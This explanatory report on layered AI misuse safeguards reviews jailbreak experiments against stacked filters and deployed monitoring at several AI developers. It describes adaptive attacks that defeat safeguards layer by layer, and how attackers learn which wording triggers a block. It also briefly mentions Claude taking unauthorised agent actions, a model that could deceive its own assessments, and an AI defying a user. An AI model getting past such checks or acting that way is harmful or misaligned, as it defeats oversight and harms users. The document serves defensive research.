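Paid attackers need weeks to test one system, so they are too expensive to use for comparing dozens of combinations of safeguards. Software can attack each layer alone and then the complete stack, with the same goals each time. Researchers can then check whether measurements of the separate layers predict how the stack performs.

The simplest automated tests use ready-made attacks. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, started with 19 published attacks and 15 safeguards, kept five attacks that worked well on unprotected models, and ran them against many combinations of safeguards. Two guard models, each used alone as an output filter, reduced attack success by an average of 67% and 71%. Used together, with either able to veto a response, they reduced it by 84%. The most protective combination Luo and Han recommend,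 which has six safeguards, reduced it by 97%. On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same six safeguards reduced it by 100% and 96%. They also blocked about 8% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while the models without safeguards rejected none.

These figures are encouraging, but the attacks were not designed to beat the safeguards. Luo and Han acknowledge that using unprotected models to choose the attacks may have left out those that target specific safeguards.

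### Seven safeguards around a small model

Alotaibi and Ahmed let the attacker adapt. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model that refuses little on its own, and later repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more. They used 100 harmful behaviours (specific tasks a model should refuse) and ran every attack three times with different random starts, for 300 attempts per configuration.

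There were two adversaries. Most of the results come from an automated search, which tries many variations of a prompt and keeps the ones that come closest to producing a harmful answer. The other adversary is a language model that rewrites its own prompts after reading the target's replies. Both took account of the safeguards in place. The table shows how often the automated search succeeded against Vicuna behind each safeguard, and how many of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered:

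| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks prompts with unusual surface features | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 75% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations about halfway through the model | 73% | 26% |
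| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds fixed instructions that make the model readier to refuse | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Gets answers to four slightly scrambled copies of the prompt and returns one from the majority | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the answer | 3% | 26% |

Only the guard model made a large difference. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five left attack success within the margin of error for the unprotected model. The search against each safeguard began with prompts from the search against the unprotected model, so it had more time to improve them. The two figures of 75% therefore don't mean that a safeguard helped the attacker.

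Some of the weak layers would have looked good on a fixed test. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts in a well-known style of attack that uses unnatural text, but none of the natural-sounding prompts that the search produced. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but none of the 300 prompts from the search.

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people who ask whether safeguards fail together may mean any of three things:

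1. Are the same behaviours reachable past each layer? One search might find a way to get a fraudulent email past the likelihood filter, and another might find a different prompt that gets one past a probe. Both layers are then vulnerable on that behaviour, even if neither prompt would beat both.
2. Do two layers fail on the same input? To find out, a tester gives the probe the exact prompt that beat the filter.
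3. What gets through the assembled stack? Here the search has to find a prompt for the fraudulent email that works with every layer in place.

The joint-miss formula applies to detectors run on the same inputs, so results from separate attacks on each layer can't be used in it. Even with figures measured on shared inputs, the formula doesn't predict how well an attacker will do against the assembled stack.

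### Are the same behaviours reachable past each layer?

Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which behaviours the search had reached for each safeguard, then calculated the correlation between each pair of safeguards' records. The fifteen correlations that don't involve the guard model range from 0.49 to 0.65. On their own, these figures look like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

In the control experiment, the search attacked the model with no safeguards, and the three runs correlated with one another at 0.620 on average. That correlation comes from running the same kind of search on the same behaviours, since there was no safeguard to cause it. Five of the fifteen pairs of safeguards had a correlation above 0.620, by at most 0.026. The three control correlations differ from one another by up to 0.094, so no pair clearly exceeds the control.

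This means that the experiment can't trace the overlap to any particular pair of safeguards. It doesn't mean that the layers fail independently, because 0.6 is a high correlation. One reason for the match is that five of these six layers hardly affected the search, so attacking two of them was much like attacking the bare model twice.

Most of the correlation comes from differences in difficulty between behaviours, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs would predict. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for each behaviour's success rate against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. By this measure, difficulty accounts for 71% of the correlation. A second method, which predicts the correlation that difficulty alone would produce, gives 83%.

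The guard model's correlations with the other layers are much lower, at 0.01 to 0.11. These are weak evidence of diversity, because very unequal miss rates keep any correlation low. The guard model and the likelihood filter have miss rates of 3% and 72%, so their correlation can't exceed about 0.11. Their actual correlation is close to that limit, so the filter probably added almost nothing to the guard.

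### Do two layers fail on the same input?

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the layers by running the same 800 prompts through each safeguard separately. These were the final prompts from all eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the bare model.

Four of the seven layers barely changed the outcome. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800 prompts, the token-anomaly statistic blocked seven, and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. They let the model's own answer through for all other prompts, whereas the guard model blocked 786 of the 800.

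The failures of the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a correlation of exactly 1 because neither detector did anything to these prompts, so each produced the same results as having no safeguard. Without a comparison to the unprotected model, a reader could wrongly conclude that the two detectors share a blind spot and that one should be removed. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including this comparison whenever anyone measures overlap between layers.

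The same comparison also shows that a detector can block many attacks while adding little protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the results with the probe correlated at 0.965 with the results for the bare model. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded.

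The shared-input test ran once on each model instead of three times, so the figures have no margin of error from repeated searches.

### What gets through the assembled stack?

With the guard model in place, so few attacks succeed that almost any method of prediction looks accurate. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested the other six layers as a stack of their own. On Vicuna, the possible estimates for that stack are very different:

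| Six layers without the guard model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Product of the six separate rates | 14% |
| Behaviours reached in all six separate attacks | 47% |
| Assembled stack, attacked directly | 57% |
| Best single layer | 65% |
| No safeguards | 74% |

The product is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.74 × 0.73 × 0.72 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14. An operator relying on this figure would expect the stack to stop six out of seven attacks, but it stopped about three.

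Multiplying the six attack success rates is misleading mainly because it counts the model's own resistance six times. With no safeguards, Vicuna already withstands 26% of the attempts, by refusing or giving a harmless answer, and each of the six rates reflects this resistance. Six layers that did nothing would each show an attack success rate of 74%, and multiplying those rates would give 0.74⁶ ≈ 0.16. Nearly all the apparent protection would therefore remain even if the layers were switched off.

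We can correct for this by counting the model's resistance only once. The aggregator, for example, lets through 0.65/0.74, or 88%, of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Multiplying the bare model's 74% by the corresponding fraction for each of the six layers gives an expected attack success rate of about 64%, somewhat higher than the real stack's 57%. The corrected figure still assumes that the layers act independently on whatever the model would have answered, and small random differences between searches affect all six fractions.

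The 47% estimate counts only the behaviours that the search reached in all six separate attacks. It allows for overlap between layers because it uses the actual lists of behaviours. It was still ten percentage points too low, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, which separate tests can't detect. Luck in the search may explain much of it. Two runs against the bare model each succeed on about 74% of behaviours, but with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67%. Counting only the behaviours where both runs succeed would therefore understate the bare model's vulnerability by seven points, even though it has no layers to interact. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of layers as small stacks and found gaps of seven to nine points. Intersecting six runs creates more chances for a behaviour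 to be excluded because of one unlucky search.

None of the four pairs let through fewer attacks than its better layer did alone. The six-layer stack improved on its best layer, from 65% to 57%, but the estimate from the intersection was 47%, so an operator who relied on it would have gotten less than half the expected improvement.

The full stack of seven layers let through seven of 300 attacks (2.3%), and the guard model alone let through nine. That is too few breaches to tell whether the other six layers added anything.

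An August version of the same study found an error in the opposite direction. The overlap between the separate failures of six layers predicted that 19% of attacks would succeed, but a direct attack on the assembled stack never succeeded, because the search found no prompt that got past every layer at once. That version used one run of the search and tighter thresholds for some of the filters. Results from separate layers can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, so an operator can't correct them by a standard amount.

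### The cost in harmless requests

False refusals are the clearest example of what separate tests miss. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven layers separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one layer. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own, though under a veto rule one would expect it to refuse only the same 60.

The extra refusals come from layers that change the model's input. The refusal-priming prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and the aggregator gives it scrambled text. Together, they can make the model refuse a question that it would have answered with either change alone.

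On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the stack refused 398. The unprotected model refused 16% of them.

The guard model alone refused 26 of the 100 harmless prompts and let through 3% of attacks. Adding the other six layers more than tripled the refusals and improved safety very little, if at all. The six layers without the guard did worse than either setup, refusing 82 harmless prompts and letting through 57% of attacks. On these figures, the guard model alone is clearly the best choice for an operator.

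But the result partly reflects these particular layers. Luo and Han's six-safeguard stack blocked only about 8% of difficult harmless prompts, and they tested configurations for security only after discarding those that made answers much worse. The probe thresholds in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack were also poorly suited to this kind of traffic. They had set the middle-layer probe to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the main test, which were designed to resemble the harmful ones.

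The early-layer probe had a more basic fault, which was that it largely detected the topic or source of a prompt rather than harm. It gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one 64% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%, but it could distinguish two collections of harmless prompts from each other 87% of the time. Anthropic's probe, which raises more false alarms on harmless science, may have a milder form of the same problem.

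### A second adversary changes the ranking

All the results so far come from the automated search. The language model that rewrites its own prompts had 24 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with a typical 720 for the search. It succeeded against the unprotected Vicuna only 22% of the time, but it got past the guard model in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the search.

Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the search's prompts tend to look like jailbreaks, which the guard detects, while the language model's prompts tend to look harmless. The guard made hardly any difference to the language-model adversary, whose attempts failed 81% of the time with the guard and 78% of the time against the bare model. Alotaibi and Ahmed nevertheless cite the 81% figure as evidence that the guard is still useful. The refusal-priming prompt, which had no measurable effect on the search, cut the language-model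 adversary's success rate from 22% to 7%.

A team that tested with only one of these adversaries would therefore have chosen the wrong layer for the other. Both adversaries attacked the same behaviours, so we can combine the published counts to see what someone with access to both would have achieved:

| Safeguard | Automated search | Language model that rewrites its prompts | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
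| None | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 76% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 69% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 21% |

The guard model is still by far the strongest single layer against an attacker who tries both methods, but such an attacker gets past it seven times as often as the automated search alone. Of the 64 attempts that succeeded against the guard by at least one method, only three succeeded by both.

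The findings about overlap did not depend on the adversary. Two runs of the second adversary against the bare model correlated at 0.296 on average, and again no pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than the control. Differences in difficulty accounted for 48% of the association for this adversary, compared with 71% for the search.

### A model that refuses more readily

The automated search succeeded in only 15% of attempts against Llama-2 alone and in none of the 300 against the seven-layer stack. The stack's perfect score means little, because it also refused all 100 harmless prompts and all 400 in the larger set. Llama-2 alone refused half of the 100 and 88% of the 400.

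Without the guard model, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks. The predicted rate was 1.3%, the share of attacks that got past every layer when the layers were tested separately. This method had also given too low an estimate on Vicuna. The best single layer, the refusal-priming prompt, let through 5.3% on its own, so adding the other five brought no measurable benefit.

The comparison between pairs of safeguards did not work on Llama-2, because so few attacks succeeded that a handful of behaviours could change a correlation drastically. The three control correlations were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that after two runs they would have concluded that no pair exceeded the control, but the third run removed the basis for that conclusion. Difficulty accounted for 34% of the association on Llama-2 and 71% on Vicuna, so its share varies between models.

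One safeguard, the perturbation aggregator, may have helped the attacker. Attacks on Llama-2 succeeded half the time behind the aggregator, compared with 15% of the time on the bare model. Most of that difference came from the prompts, because those found by searching against the aggregator worked 42% of the time even without it. The same prompts worked 53% of the time with it. The gap between those two rates could be chance, but the aggregator could plausibly have caused it. The defense relies on scrambling to break an attack, so that most of the scrambled copies produce refusals. If scrambling instead disrupts the model's tendency to refuse, most copies produce harmful answers, and the aggregator returns one of them.

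### How reliable were the graders?

Every attack success rate in the study depends on a language model that judged from each answer whether the attack had succeeded. When Alotaibi and Ahmed submitted the same answer again, the verdict changed in 4.7% of cases, so they had the model judge each distinct answer five times and used the majority verdict.

The grader also refused to judge 240 of about 8,000 answers, apparently because they were objectionable. A second grader from another developer judged 167 of the 240 to be successful attacks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success by seven to nine points for most safeguards.

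The two graders agreed on 78% to 87% of the answers that the first grader had judged, depending on the run. Their agreement was only fair to moderate after adjustment for chance.

One of the researchers then labelled a sample of 618 answers, which deliberately included the hardest cases, without seeing the grader's verdicts. When the grader's five votes had split, the researcher agreed with the majority 56% of the time, which is no better than chance. Even when all five votes had matched, agreement was only 79%. Overall, the researcher counted 494 successful attacks and the automated graders counted 402.

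These errors are too small to explain the largest differences, such as 3% against 74% for the guard model. When the human labels were substituted, attack success rose by at most six points for any safeguard, and no pair of the other six exceeded the control correlation. The errors matter more for the comparison between 47% and 57%. A behaviour drops out of the intersection if the grader wrongly marks one of six successful attacks as a failure, so grading errors probably make the intersection too optimistic.

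The models are a greater limitation. Both have about seven billion parameters and date from 2023, and each attack was a single message. Alotaibi and Ahmed make no claim about frontier systems, where their method would also be difficult to apply because it needs attacks that succeed fairly often. Paid attackers found only one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's latest filters, far too few to calculate how the failures of two layers correlate.

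### Layers that use different methods

Most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's layers depend on a language model in some way. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) compared how well four language-model judges and a list of 174 hand-written text patterns screened actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block, and no attacker adapted to the safeguards.

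Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both, but 5.2% did. The pattern list alone missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the list and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate),

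where the typical rate is the geometric mean of the individual rates. For the two judges, that is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. Pairs of judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the list with one judge 1.9 to 2.1, if referring an action to a human doesn't count as stopping it. Buying the judges from different companies made little difference.

Improving a layer didn't necessarily improve the stack. An extra set of patterns for cloud services reduced the list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, again with referrals counted as misses. But no group of three judges had let through any of the dangerous actions the list newly caught, so adding the extra patterns to those groups brought no benefit.

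These results support combining different kinds of detector, but only where each one works well. On a separate set of mostly cloud and software-delivery actions, the pattern list missed 53% of the dangerous ones. On another team's collection, where every layer missed most cases, the pattern list's misses overlapped much more with the judges' misses. As Yang points out, an attacker who knows the patterns can also write an action that matches none of them.

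### Testing and concealing the layers

The research organisation FAR.AI, working with the UK AI Security Institute, found that an attacker could defeat a layered pipeline one layer at a time (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*). The team built the pipeline themselves from open models, probably much smaller ones than commercial services use. But they allowed its filters a 15% false alarm rate, which should have made the attacker's job harder than on a real service.

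They first recommend hiding which component blocked a request. Every refusal should have the same format and take the same time, whether it comes from the input filter, the model or the output filter. In the earlier example of two independent detectors, knowing which one blocked a request could cut an attacker's work to a fifth. The drawback is that an operator has to delay the quick refusals to match the slow ones.

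McKenzie and colleagues also advise keeping the models used as live filters strictly separate from publicly available ones. An attacker can practise on a public model with unlimited queries and without being noticed, and attacks that work on it may also work on a closely related filter.

Their third recommendation is to test the assembled system with attacks designed to get through several layers. The results apply only to the arrangement the team tested. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the same seven components in a different order make a different system, because some components change the input to the next one.

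## Layered safeguards in deployed AI services

The stacks in these experiments only screened text. A company with a live service can also close accounts, review past conversations and repair a filter after someone gets past it. Outsiders can't easily test these measures, so most of the evidence about them comes from the companies.

### Five practices at three levels

In August 2026 a research organisation that studies AI governance released GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*. It sorts what developers do against the worst kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, into five practices:

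| Level | Practice | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-training data filtering | Removes dangerous material before the model learns from it |
| Model | Post-training | Trains the model further, for instance to refuse harmful requests |
| Deployment | Monitoring | Checks requests and answers, live or afterwards |
| Deployment | Access control | Decides who may use the model, and in which version |
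| Governance | Pre-deployment evaluation | Tests the model to decide on release conditions and design the other safeguards |

Data filtering has an advantage over other safeguards because no prompt can extract something the model never learned. But a model with a search tool may still find the material, and dangerous projects also rely on ordinary science that nobody would filter out. Developers can instead try to remove knowledge after training, a process called unlearning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that current unlearning algorithms can be fragile and can unexpectedly affect other abilities.

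Refusal training was not enough by itself in 2025. Anthropic wrote in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that many publicly known universal jailbreaks could get past the refusals of most AI models. Models now differ widely. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests by the data company Scale AI with 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, gave a violating answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Filters around the closed models may explain some of the difference. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without monitoring or access control, so only the two model-level practices remain.

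Pre-deployment evaluation can protect people indirectly by showing which other safeguards a product needs. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Tests before launch showed that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, so Anthropic added new detection methods and an option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes using evaluations to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards. If the model fails at tasks closely related to causing severe harm, misuse is less of a concern.

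The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, judged that all current techniques are flawed but that layering them can give much better protection. This is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and the tests of combined safeguards gave mixed results. Whether the judgement holds for a particular service depends on what its layers do.

### One conversation through Anthropic's safeguards

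Suppose someone with basic scientific training spends several weeks asking Claude for help with a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's two descriptions from 2025, that person would face the following obstacles:

1. The model itself may refuse, because Anthropic trained it to.
2. Real-time classifiers check the requests and the answers, and can block them.
3. Slower and more powerful classifiers look through conversations later for jailbreaks.
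4. Staff investigate patterns of violations, and can warn the user or close the account.
5. If a jailbreak defeats all of this, Anthropic may hear about it from paid attackers, or from firms it hires to watch public forums and black markets. It can then repair the filters.

The real-time classifiers are the Constitutional Classifiers that paid attackers tested. Before release, Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, which produced about 10,000 test cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked 64.6% of WMDP, a published set of questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and 72.3% of a published test of practical virology. Anthropic did not expect them to block everything in these two sets, because the sets' makers had left out the most dangerous questions. The lower figures are therefore weak evidence of how often the classifiers miss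 dangerous requests. They do suggest that the classifiers block much neighbouring science, and would often have refused a virologist with an honest reason to ask one of those questions.

When a classifier flags a likely request for spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's response. Anthropic stops the answer entirely only in a narrow set of cases. Steering inconveniences an innocent user less than a refusal does, but it changes the model's input, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found that two layers that change the input can together cause refusals that neither would cause alone.

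Later review can use larger models because no user is waiting for the result. It can also show whether anyone took advantage of a filter being off. After Anthropic discovered that its biology filters had been off for 133 million contractor chats, it had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every human message from the period. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

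That is reassuring, but people read only transcripts the model had flagged. To estimate how much the model missed, they would also have had to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed. Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its contractors, where the filters were off.

Anthropic exempts some organisations from real-time blocking if it would obstruct their legitimate work. It manually checks each applicant's legitimacy, information security and compliance with Anthropic's policies. These exemptions let the company run a stricter filter for everyone else, but someone who steals an exempt customer's access key wouldn't need a jailbreak to get past the filter. Anthropic considers this kind of attack unlikely, monitors exempt accounts and has outside firms look for leaked keys. It doesn't say in its report how many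 customers have exemptions.

Anthropic has changed the stack considerably since May 2025. The report mentioned classifiers that read the model's internals as a possible future measure, and the company has since built the probe that screens every exchange. It also worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to add a classifier that detects queries about nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the classifier caught 94.8% of these queries in tests and raised no false alarms. The tests used synthetic prompts, and a small test can't establish a very low false alarm rate. Even if a test of 300 harmless prompts raised no false alarms, for example, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

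### How quickly a company can repair a filter

If a service's safeguards never change, attackers have unlimited time to find and exploit gaps in them. Repairing those gaps quickly shortens the time a successful attack stays useful, so it can compensate for a detector's misses in a way that adding another detector can't.

Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red teaming, which it split into two halves by date. A language model wrote many variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, and the team trained a new classifier on those variations. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and one or two hours to evaluate, though deploying it could take days.

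Splitting the prompts by date makes this a better test than splitting them randomly, because the classifier had to handle attacks that people invented later. But those people had not faced the new classifier, and an adaptive attacker would have abandoned the blocked methods and looked for others. Anthropic expects some future attacks to require entirely new defences, which it estimates would take weeks or months to develop.

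The company also forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or at most 37 to 73 days a year. If each jailbreak lasted five days before a repair, there could be between seven and fifteen of them in a year. Someone who needs guidance over several weeks would be interrupted repeatedly, but could save up questions for the days when a jailbreak works. The interruptions are a greater obstacle when the attacker often needs one answer before they can ask the next question. By February 2026, Anthropic was making repairs more slowly than it had hoped.

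### Two-tier monitors at OpenAI and Google

Other developers also divide monitoring between a detector that uses little compute and one that uses more, but the first detector's task varies. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a monitor for biological risks in which a fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model assesses how dangerous the content is. Google's researchers studied an arrangement for Gemini in which a probe first looks for misuse directly and passes only the doubtful cases to the second stage.

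Recognising biology is much easier than recognising a weapons project, so OpenAI's first tier can have a low miss rate without refusing anyone. But the second tier, which takes more compute, then has to process every harmless question about biology. If 2% of a service's traffic concerns the subject, the second tier processes all of that 2%, even if none of it is suspicious. Google's arrangement sends on less traffic, but it depends on the probe's uncertainty estimates being reliable. GuardChain missed most unfamiliar attacks because an early stage passed them with high confidence.

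An attacker would therefore try to make a biological question look like something else to get past the topic classifier, but would try to get a confident low score from the probe. In both systems, only another layer, such as later review or account monitoring, can catch a request that gets past the classifier or probe.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

The self-assessment method that Anthropic described in October 2026 is a form of later review. Zhang and colleagues explain that Claude reports whether the user may have requested something harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence reason.

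The method takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the whole conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory. A separate classifier would have to process it all again. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the additional computation at under 2%.

According to the same account, Claude first learned to imitate example assessments that a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote using Anthropic's full safety rules. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts and categories, and priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. When Anthropic left out all training examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud, detection in the omitted category hardly fell, so self-assessment seems to draw on what the model had already learned about harm.

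At a 1% false alarm rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 matched 78% of a stronger classifier's flags overall and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another detector, so they leave out any harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. If the stronger classifier finds 90% of harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one, self-assessment would find about 70% to 80% of all harmful conversations, depending on how many it catches of the 10% that the stronger classifier misses. A model that learned from a stronger one may well miss the same conversations, which would put the figure near the lower end.

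The large-scale misuse the method has found is better evidence that it adds to the older layers, which had missed whole operations as well as occasional messages. The 凤凰网 article describes more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September the method also led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams.

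### Can a deceived model notice the deception?

The same model holds the conversation and assesses it. The software developer Andrew O'Shei (2026) criticises this arrangement in a blog post, *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. He concedes that small moderation models often lack the reasoning to understand a conversation, but argues that they are at least separate from the model that an attacker has persuaded to cooperate. If a prompt has convinced Claude that a request is legitimate, Claude may still believe so when it writes the assessment.

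The BELLS tests give some reason to expect the second question to help, because general models often answered requests that they had classified as harmful. However, those models classified each prompt in a separate call, while self-assessment directly follows the conversation that contains the attack.

The 凤凰网 article reports that when Anthropic experimented with using self-assessment to block answers in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. The article attributes this to feedback, because a blocked attacker can tell which wording caused the block and try again. Anthropic instead hides the assessments from attackers, who continue without knowing that their conversation has a high priority score.

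If the service hides the verdict, users get no feedback from it but still receive the answer. That is acceptable when a scam needs thousands of messages, because staff can close the account after the first few dozen. It is much less useful when a single answer can do the damage. Hiding the verdict also doesn't remove the shared weakness that worries O'Shei. To measure that weakness, Anthropic would have to publish the share of successfully jailbroken conversations that self-assessment flagged. The operations it discovered show that this share isn't zero.

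Self-assessment might also have to cover Claude's own conduct. It has already flagged cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions that the user had not authorised. But a model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also deceive them in its assessments, which would make a separate monitor essential. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment, for subtle misuse over many turns, and fixed controls that no model can bypass by arguing.

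### Misuse spread over many requests

A false alarm rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking, or even for human review of individual conversations. Anthropic makes this rate workable by grouping the flags by organisation every night and referring customers with repeated high-priority flags to staff.

Suppose a customer has 100 conversations a day. If all are harmless and false alarms are independent, self-assessment will flag one on average, and the chance of ten or more flags is less than one in ten million. If 20 are harmful, it will flag about 16 of them and perhaps one harmless one. A threshold of ten flags a day would easily separate the two cases.

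In practice, however, false alarms are not independent. A company that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses will produce many suspicious conversations, and grouping them would move the company to the top of the list. Anthropic therefore lets an administrator add a label to the assessment instruction saying that the user has permission to study a particular system. Claude then passes work on that system but still flags attacks on any other.

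Grouping conversations can also reveal misuse that no single conversation contains. An attacker can divide a project into requests that all look ordinary, and a filter that checks one message at a time can't detect the plan, however accurate it is. Suppose an account makes ten requests, each twice as common among attackers as among other users. One such request is little cause for concern. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, all ten together multiply the odds that the account is malicious by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If only one account in 100,000 is malicious, the probability for this account rises to about 1%, which is enough to justify reviewing it but not closing it.

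*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes an earlier Anthropic method for this kind of review. A model summarizes each interaction and then examines the summaries together. Anthropic uses the method to find activity such as automated influence campaigns, in which each post may be unobjectionable on its own.

All such methods need a record of past conversations, but some business customers pay for a service that keeps none. Until recently, Anthropic could screen these customers' requests only one at a time. In November 2026, it opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the safeguards as a way to spot misuse across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

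Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains the mechanism. The customer stores the requests and answers, encrypted with its own keys. Only automated monitors on the provider's side can read them, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't. When the monitors find a suspicious pattern, they write an alert that contains none of the conversation, and the customer's security team collects it and investigates. (Anthropic calls the alert a "Safety Case", which has nothing to do with the structured safety argument of the same name.)

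Pogorelec cites an operation against about 50 organisations as an example of what the older filters could miss. An AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. A monitor that checks only the request to use a password can't determine where the password came from.

The new system seems best suited to catching a dishonest employee, a stolen account or an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the customer wants to stop all of these. It offers less protection if the customer is responsible, since the people who receive the alert may be the ones who planned the misuse. The system is too new for there to be figures on how often it misses misuse or raises false alarms.

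### The burden on legitimate users

Computer security professionals have the most obvious grounds for complaint about safeguards, since they use the same techniques as attackers. In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco (2026) of Cisco's security research group Talos argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams during live incidents, while attackers work without such limits. He urges organisations to control the AI they depend on for defence.

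This complaint can be valid even when the average refusal rate is low. If a filter refuses one request in 2,000, and all the refusals fall on the 1% of requests that concern security, it refuses one security request in 20. A team also can't wait for a manual exemption during an incident.

Oathout and colleagues point out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. They therefore count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and score the request and the response separately. An operator who measures only harmful answers would favour a model that refused all security questions.

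Scientists have a similar problem. The quick repairs that cut attack success to 0.53% also raised the share of GPQA biology questions wrongly blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic believes that more training examples of harmless advanced biology would reduce these errors. The figures come from a test of the repair method, not from live traffic, but they show that a hurried fix can make a filter block more than it needs to.

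Some critics argue that making a model resistant to misuse can distort its behaviour more generally. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (simeon_c, 2026) blames safety training for an incident in which an AI system defied the writer's co-founder. On this view, a model that has learned to withstand persistent, clever manipulation becomes paranoid about anything near a forbidden subject. This is one person's interpretation of one incident. If it is right, it is a reason to put more of the protection in separate detectors, which a company can adjust without changing how the model treats its users.

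Besides granting exemptions, providers can also send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, Claude Fable 5 did this openly for biology and cybersecurity requests, with a notice telling users that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead. But it secretly gave worse answers to users suspected of building competing AI models. After protests in June 2026, Anthropic promised to make that safeguard visible too and to send those requests to Opus 4.8. It expected the change to cause more false alarms and gave no date for reducing them.

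The episode shows a conflict between security and fairness to users. McKenzie and colleagues advised companies to hide which component had blocked a request, because that information helps attackers. Hiding that a safeguard acted gives attackers even less information, but an innocent user then receives a bad answer, has no reason to distrust it and can't appeal. A uniform, visible refusal reveals less than an explanation would, and the user still knows to look elsewhere.

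### Anthropic's release pause

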